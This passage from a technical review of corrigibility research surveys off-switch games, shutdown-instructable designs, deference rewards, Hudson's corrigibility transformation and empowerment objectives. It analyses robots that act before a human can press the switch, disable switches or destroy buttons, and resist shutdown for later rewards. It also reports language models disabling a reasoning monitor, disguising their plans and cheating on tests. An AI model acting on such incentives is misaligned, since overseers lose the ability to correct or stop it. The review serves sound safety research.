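If the values simply add, so that f(u₁, u₂) = u₁ + u₂, the group is corrigible exactly when each robot is individually corrigible. This works because the exponential of a sum is a product:

exp((u₁ + u₂)/β) = exp(u₁/β) × exp(u₂/β)

When Robot 1 waits, the chance that the human allows its action is therefore 1/(1 + exp(−u₁/β)), the same as if Robot 1 were alone, whatever u₂ is and whatever Robot 2 does. Robot 2 adds the same amount to the value of each of Robot 1's options, so their ranking doesn't change. This result holds for any beliefs and any number of robots. For example, if one household robot waters the garden and another sorts the recycling, and neither job affects the value of the other, adding the second robot gives neither a new reason to bypass their owner.

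### Two advertising campaigns

The paper's main counterexample has two robots that each control an advertising campaign, under a marketing manager who can stop either one. If both campaigns run, they share a budget 40/60, so the joint value is 0.4u₁ + 0.6u₂. Each robot's best estimate is 0.48 for the value of its own campaign and −0.48 for the other. All the standard deviations are 1, and the manager's β is 1.

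With these numbers, a robot on its own waits if its best estimate is no more than 0.5 from 0, so both robots are individually corrigible. Together they face these expected payoffs, with Robot 1's estimate first and Robot 2's second:

| | Robot 2 acts | Robot 2 waits | Robot 2 switches off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robot 1 acts | −0.10, 0.10 | 0.41, 0.03 | 0.48, −0.48 |
| Robot 1 waits | −0.18, 0.39 | 0.39, 0.40 | 0.49, 0.01 |
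| Robot 1 switches off | −0.48, 0.48 | 0.01, 0.49 | 0, 0 |

If both robots plan to wait, Robot 1 can raise its estimated payoff from 0.39 to 0.41 by acting instead. Robot 2 then does better by acting too, because its estimated payoff is 0.10 if it acts and 0.03 if it waits. The only equilibrium is for both to act, even though each robot estimates that the outcome would be better if both waited.

What matters to Robot 1 is how much its action changes the result, given what Robot 2 does. If Robot 2 acts, adding the first campaign changes the value by

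0.4u₁ + 0.6u₂ − u₂ = 0.4(u₁ − u₂)

Robot 1's best estimate of this difference is 0.38, with a variance of 0.32. The threshold for waiting is half the variance when β is 1, so it falls from 0.5 to 0.16. Robot 1's estimate is now above the threshold, so it doesn't wait. The shared budget lowers the estimate only slightly but removes most of the uncertainty that made the manager's judgement worth having.

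Agrawal and colleagues describe the robots' motive as pre-emption. A robot that waits lets the manager run only the other campaign, which the robot expects to lose money. The manager knows the true profits, so waiting is risky only because she might choose that option by mistake. If she never made mistakes, waiting would be at least as good as any other choice for both robots, however the values combined. The paper shows this for robots that are certain of the values. The result also holds under uncertainty, because it holds for every possible pair of values.

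In this example, the robots harm the manager by refusing to defer, if either robot's beliefs are accurate. Both robots acting is worth 0.49 less than both waiting by Robot 1's estimate, and 0.30 less by Robot 2's.

Even a small departure from additive values can make a group of robots incorrigible. Suppose two campaigns are worth 0.15 more together than the sum of their separate values, and both robots estimate each campaign at 0.4, again with a standard deviation of 1 and a β of 1. Either robot would wait if it were alone, because 0.4 is below the threshold of 0.5. But if the other robot acts, its own action adds an expected 0.55, so it acts too. Both acting is therefore an equilibrium, and the group isn't corrigible. If the robots' beliefs are right, this slightly helps the manager, since both acting is worth 0.95 and both waiting about 0.93. A loss of group corrigibility can leave the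 human better or worse off, depending on how the actions combine and how often she errs.

### Where robots ask for help

Dable-Heath, Vodenicharski and Bishop (2025), in *On Corrigibility and Alignment in Multi Agent Games*, mapped the conditions under which robots ask a human to choose for them. Each robot can make one of two moves or ask the human, and it is unsure which of two payoff tables applies. One axis of the map is the probability the robot gives to one of the tables, so the robot is most uncertain in the middle. The other axis is the probability that the human chooses rationally in the robot's favour; otherwise, she picks the worst option available. They computed this for two games, one between two robots that should both accept supervision and one between a defender and an adversary.

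In the simplest two-robot case, the robots share the human's payoff but are unsure which of them should process which resource. If the two possible payoff tables are equally likely, the paper's payoffs imply that both robots ask the human when they think she is right more than two thirds of the time. If their beliefs are correct, declining to ask at these odds helps her. For example, if she is right half the time, acting without asking is worth 3 and asking is worth 2.5. The more certain the robots are about the table, the more reliable she has to be for them to ask.

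When one of the possible tables puts the robots in conflict, each robot's best move depends on the other's. Strangely, in part of the map, a robot then asks more often as the human becomes less rational. Dable-Heath and colleagues attribute this to the interaction of several agents, but it may partly result from the way they model the human. The two payoffs in the conflict table always add up to 5, yet when both robots ask a rational human, each expects to get 4, which no outcome could give them both. The table also has no separate payoff for the human, so it can't show whether she gains or loses when a robot doesn't ask.

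The defender game was motivated by cybersecurity. Only the defender can ask for help, and the human sees the adversary's move before she answers. Averaged over all pairs of symmetric two-move games, how reliable the human must be for the defender to ask her falls almost linearly as the defender's uncertainty grows. For example, if the same amount is at stake whichever move is right, a defender that is 70% sure of its choice should ask only a human who is right more than 70% of the time. When the human never errs or chooses at random, the results match those of the original off-switch game.

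As with a single robot, a defender that refuses to ask the human helps her if its beliefs are accurate and can harm her if they aren't. Dable-Heath and colleagues expect defenders to ask less when they have more possible moves and face more adversaries, because an unreliable human's answer then gives them less information.

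## Designs that do not rest on uncertainty about preferences

In the off-switch game, a robot that is certain of its owner's preferences will not wait for an owner who makes mistakes. Suppose the household robot is certain, and right, that throwing out the box of old papers is worth 4 to her. There is a 10% chance that she will mistake it for another box and press the switch. Waiting for her has an expected value of 3.6, which is less than 4, so the robot throws the papers out before she can reach the switch.

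A designer may still want the robot to stop, because a robot can be certain and wrong. If the human needs the papers, throwing them out is worth −10 to her, and she has a 90% chance of preventing it if the robot obeys. Obedience loses her 0.4 on average when the robot is right and saves her 9 when it is wrong, so she is better off with obedience if robots this certain are wrong more than about 4% of the time. The robot can't reach this conclusion because it assigns zero probability to being wrong. It needs a reason to stop that doesn't depend on what it believes she wants.

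### Obedience to a vigilant human

Carey and Everitt specify how the robot should behave but not what makes it behave that way. They call a robot shutdown instructable if it meets the three conditions of their guarantee, which are obedience, vigilance and caution (a shutdown would not leave the human below neutral). Obedience requires that the robot and any agents it has created be certain to shut down if she asks, even in situations where she would normally never ask.

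The proof that such a robot leaves her no worse than neutral on average depends on what she knows when she decides. If her information favours stopping, she asks for a shutdown and gets it. Otherwise, the robot's policy is worth at least as much to her as a shutdown. Her average outcome is therefore at least as good as a shutdown, which has a value of 0 or more under the third condition.

Her mistaken press doesn't undermine this argument, because a vigilant human may ask for a shutdown more often than she needs to. The robot stops and she misses a benefit of 4. The guarantee no longer holds if she lets the robot continue when she has reason to stop it.

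A robot could instead work out for itself when to stop, which Carey and Everitt call shutdown alignment. This robot doesn't need constant supervision, and it could ignore the mistaken press and gain her the 4. But if her wishes change, it may leave her worse off than a shutdown would. Carey and Everitt prove that a robot avoids this under every change in her wishes and behaviour that keeps her vigilant if and only if it is obedient and ensures her vigilance. Their manipulative chatbot stops whenever it should, but it doesn't meet these conditions because it disobeys its user. If she came to want simply to be obeyed, the chatbot would be worth −1 to her, and a shutdown would be worth 0.

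Jessica Taylor proposed causal indifference in 2016 to improve on utility indifference. The robot adds its normal utility if nobody presses the button to its shutdown utility if somebody does, and maximises the total. It ignores any influence it has over the press, so it has no reason to cause or prevent one, but it has a reason to prepare for one. Suppose that the software for the building-site machines is worth 10 without a halt function and 9 with one, and that failing to halt after a press is worth −k. The total is 9 with the function and 10 − k without it, so the robot includes the function if k is above 1. It still has no reason to keep people properly informed.

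Carey and Everitt also offer an algorithm that maximises any chosen reward subject to the three conditions. It produces a shutdown-instructable robot whenever one is possible. The strongest objection, which they raise themselves, is that the definitions of vigilance and caution refer to the human's true utility, and designers who could write that down could simply have the robot maximise it. In practice, designers would need approximations. AI advisers that debate a plan, or tools that detect lying, might help keep the human vigilant, and penalties for large or irreversible effects might keep the robot cautious. Carey and Everitt expect some of these methods to fall short, because the guarantee requires vigilance with probability 1.

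Their definition also permits manipulation unrelated to shutdown. A robot might cure cancer while manipulating people into giving it more computing power. A vigilant human would let it continue, because the cure and the manipulation together are good for her on balance.

### Rewards for deference that outweigh the task

Nayebi (2025), in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, builds obedience into the robot's rewards, which have five parts:

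1. deference, which is +1 for waiting for the human and −1 for acting without her or switching itself off;
2. switch access, a penalty for changing the probability that the switch works;
3. truthfulness, which is +1 if everything the robot says is true and −1 otherwise;
4. low impact, a penalty for changing how well a range of other goals could be achieved;
5. the task reward, which lies between −B and B.

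The robot maximises a weighted sum of the five. Nayebi describes the ranking as lexicographic, which normally means that no amount of a lower item can outweigh a higher one. Here, the ranking holds only because the rewards are bounded and the weights are far enough apart. By acting instead of waiting, the robot loses 2 units of deference. At most, it could gain 2 units of truthfulness, 1 of low impact and 2B of task reward. With weights w₁ to w₅, it always waits if

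2w₁ > 2w₃ + w₄ + 2Bw₅

If B is 10 and the smallest possible impact penalty is 1, weights of 43, 23, 22, 21 and 1 meet this condition and the others in the theorem. By acting at once, the robot with the papers would then gain 0.4 in task reward but lose 86 in deference reward. So it waits, and the owner's mistaken press leaves her with 0 instead of 4.

The robot defers to the human however unreliable she is, but she benefits only if she uses her control well. In Nayebi's counterexample, an action is worth −2 to the human, switching the robot off is worth −1, and she approves everything. The robot defers perfectly, so it takes the action and she ends up with −2 instead of −1. To guarantee a benefit, Nayebi adds Carey and Everitt's conditions of vigilance and caution.

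The drawback of this design is that the robot has to ask about every mug and cushion. Its private information need not be wasted when it asks, though, if it can tell her what it knows, as in the file-deletion game with messages. The task reward gives Nayebi's robot a reason to tell her, provided that the low-impact penalty doesn't rule out the message.

Designers also have to measure all five rewards accurately. For language models, Nayebi suggests measuring truthfulness by fact-checking and deference by the probability that the model produces a stop signal. In one round, the bound on the chance of failure grows in proportion to the errors in the learned rewards and in the robot's planning. In the game, a refusal takes effect automatically, so the theorem doesn't show that a robot would respect a refusal it was free to ignore.

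A more serious problem is that, over many rounds, rewarding deference can give the robot a reason to stop its owner from switching it off. Suppose a reward loses 10% of its value with each round of delay, and the robot sees its owner about to press the switch by mistake. If it waits, it earns 1 unit of reward for deferring and is then off for good. If it acts before she can press the switch, it loses 1 unit now but stays on, and by waiting in every later round it can earn deference rewards worth up to 9 units today. Counting deference rewards alone, bypassing her is worth up to 8 units and waiting is worth 1. A larger weight on deference doesn't help, because it multiplies both figures.

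Nayebi's theorem for many rounds excludes this case by requiring the safety margins to exceed anything the robot could gain later. Nayebi notes that increasing the weight on deference can't meet this requirement once a reward in the next round counts for at least half as much as one now. The suggested remedy is to cap the size of the rewards (clipping).

### Rewarding the robot as if it had refused

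A robot that doesn't care about later rewards can't be tempted to disobey now for the sake of rewards in future rounds. Hudson (2026), in *Corrigibility Transformation*, uses this idea to alter almost any goal that designers already have, in three steps:

1. Give the robot a free way to refuse shutdowns and other updates to its goal. It then has no reason to spend anything on other ways to prevent them.
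2. Estimate how well each action would serve the original goal if the robot refused all updates.
3. Reward the robot for choosing an action according to that estimate, even if it accepts updates, and add a small bonus for accepting them. The reward arrives as soon as the robot chooses, and it gives no weight to later rewards.

The coffee robot from the start of the report shows the effect. With its 20% risk of a shutdown, its loss of 0.5 for disabling the switch and a bonus of 0.1 for accepting updates, its options are worth:

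| Choice | Original goal | Transformed goal |
|---|---|---|
| Leave the switch alone and refuse shutdown | 10 | 10 |
| Leave the switch alone and accept shutdown | 8 | 10.1 |
| Disable the switch and refuse shutdown | 9.5 | 9.5 |
| Disable the switch and accept shutdown | 9.5 | 9.6 |

The transformed robot goes to get the coffee and stops if anyone tells it to. Hudson proves that the method works for any original goal that assigns no intrinsic value to which goal the robot has. Until someone requests an update, the robot performs as well as it would have under the original goal, as long as the world reacts to the robot's actions and not to its goal.

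A robot with this design loses little usefulness, because it doesn't have to ask before it acts. It picks up the box of papers, and when the owner presses the switch by mistake, it stops and she misses the 4. It stops even if it thinks she is wrong, so she doesn't have to be reliable, but she does have to notice problems in time. Hudson warns that a robot that accepts updates may still do significant damage before anyone can request one.

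Designers must specify which channels count as legitimate and ensure that disrupting them leaves the robot worse off. The second requirement is the method's weak point. Suppose disabling the switch shortened the coffee robot's route and gained it 0.5. The last two values for the transformed goal would rise to 10.5 and 10.6, and the robot would disable its switch, much as the indifferent robot took Carey's slightly profitable detour. It would still be corrigible by Hudson's definition, because avoiding shutdown played no part in its choice. Hudson acknowledges that a robot could prevent a shutdown as a side effect, and suggests adding incentives for cautious behaviour. An extension of the method penalises the robot for creating agents that resist correction, but it assumes that designers can list the actions that would create them.

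Hudson tested the transformation in a gridworld, a simulated environment made of tiles, where the robot was meant to disable an unauthorised shutdown signal but accept an authorised one. Robots trained on the transformed goal usually did both, while those trained in the standard way, with extra rewards for updates, or with a hard-coded rule to accept updates almost never did.

In another experiment, three language models were given coding tests that they could pass only by cheating. They were told that a monitor would read their reasoning and shut them down if it detected a plan to cheat. When the models had the ordinary goal of passing the tests and knew how to disable the monitor, they disabled it 73% of the time. When the prompt described the transformed goal, they did so 1% of the time, and attempts to disguise their reasoning fell from 17% to 0.1%. They still cheated about 92% of the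 time, since the transformation leaves the original goal in place. Hudson changed only the prompt, so the result shows that models can follow a description of such a goal, but training them to have one remains untested.

### Incomplete preferences and strict priorities

The philosopher Elliott Thornley proposes giving a robot incomplete preferences, so that it has no preference between being shut down earlier and later. This differs from indifference, because a small bonus for one option would make an indifferent robot prefer that option but would not give this robot a preference. In Hudson's description, the robot compares only histories of the same length. Among histories long enough for a delivery, the coffee robot values leaving the switch alone at 10 and disabling it at 9.5, so it leaves the switch alone.

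By the same reasoning, the robot with the papers wouldn't give up anything to avoid the mistaken press, and its owner wouldn't get the 4. Hudson objects that the design can reduce performance and doesn't ensure corrigibility, because the robot treats a tiny chance of surviving a shutdown command as a certainty. It might then plan for what it will do after the command instead of making sure that it stops.

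In their follow-up paper, Benavoli and colleagues argue that safe AI must combine uncertainty about what people want, room for incomplete preferences, and utilities in which some things outrank any amount of others. These incomplete preferences are the human's, whereas in Thornley's design they are the robot's.

The case for ranking obedience strictly above finishing tasks is that no fixed bonus for obedience is always large enough. Suppose obeying a shutdown command is worth 10 to a robot and finishing a task is worth 4. The robot obeys if it has two tasks left, worth 8, but not if it has three, worth 12. A larger bonus only raises the number of tasks at which it disobeys. An infinite bonus would make it obey every time, but it would also make the robot useless, because infinity plus 4 is no better than infinity plus 3, so the robot couldn't tell good work from bad.

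Benavoli and colleagues therefore give each option two scores, one for following the shutdown instruction and one for the tasks. The robot compares task scores only when the shutdown scores are tied, so (1, 0) beats (0, 12), and (1, 4) beats (1, 3). They recommend building this ranking into the robot, because it may fail to learn the ranking from people's choices. If the data don't record whether the person had asked for a shutdown, the robot learns a fixed preference for staying on or for switching off.

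This robot obeys the mistaken press no matter how certain it is about its owner's preferences, and the owner again misses out on the 4. The ranking alone makes it obey, so a robot doesn't need uncertainty to obey a shutdown command. Uncertainty does affect the task score, because without it the robot would stop when told but never consult an owner who makes mistakes.

The main weakness is that the model has the human give her instruction before the robot moves. The ranking stops the robot from defying a command it has received, but not from acting before she can give one, as the robot with the papers would. Benavoli and colleagues also assume that her errors affect the tasks but never the shutdown instruction, which they consider simple enough for her to get right. The robot would obey a mistaken shutdown instruction, but their model doesn't count the resulting loss.

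Strict priority also works badly for vaguer rules. A robot that ranked "do not kill" above everything else might refuse to drive to fetch coffee, because any drive carries some risk of a fatal accident. Benavoli and colleagues think shutdown is easier to handle, since the instruction is clear and people can prepare for its consequences. For example, an aircraft's autopilot can switch off safely because a pilot is there to take over.

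### Preserving people's power to choose

Heitzig and Potham (2026), in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, describe a robot that tries to increase people's power to reach their goals, whatever those goals are. They don't reward obedience directly, and the robot doesn't try to learn what anyone wants. It considers a wide range of possible goals and estimates each person's chance of achieving each one, using a model of human behaviour that includes mistakes. They measure power in bits, so a person who can reliably bring about any one of eight outcomes has 3 bits. When the robot adds up power across people, it gives more weight to those who have least.

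This robot has a reason to ask for confirmation because people make mistakes. Suppose its owner wants one of two things done, gives the wrong answer 10% of the time, and values a result 1% less for each step of delay. If the robot obeys her first order, her chance of getting what she wants, discounted for delay, is 0.89. One request for confirmation raises this to 0.96. A second request would lower it slightly, because she might fail to confirm a correct order and have to start again.

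In Heitzig and Potham's model, the robot's response to a mistaken press depends on whether the switch pauses or destroys it. The robot lets its owner pause it unless she is too likely to press a button or its help adds too much to her power. If it allows the pause, she loses the benefit of 4 until she restarts it. For most settings of the model, the robot disables a button that would destroy it, because pressing it would permanently end its help to her.

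Designers don't have to specify anyone's actual preferences, but they do have to get the range of possible goals and the model of human behaviour right. The strongest objection is that the robot relies on its own estimate of how much it helps. A robot that wrongly considers itself indispensable has the most reason to resist being paused, and people may urgently need to stop it. Button presses can't correct this error either, because the model assigns a fixed probability to each kind of press. A press therefore carries no more information about whether the robot is doing harm than the faulty relay did in the off-switch game. Heitzig and Potham say it isn't clear that refusing to be paused or destroyed is undesirable when the refusal increases people's power as they measure it, and they call for independent attempts to find flaws in the whole approach.
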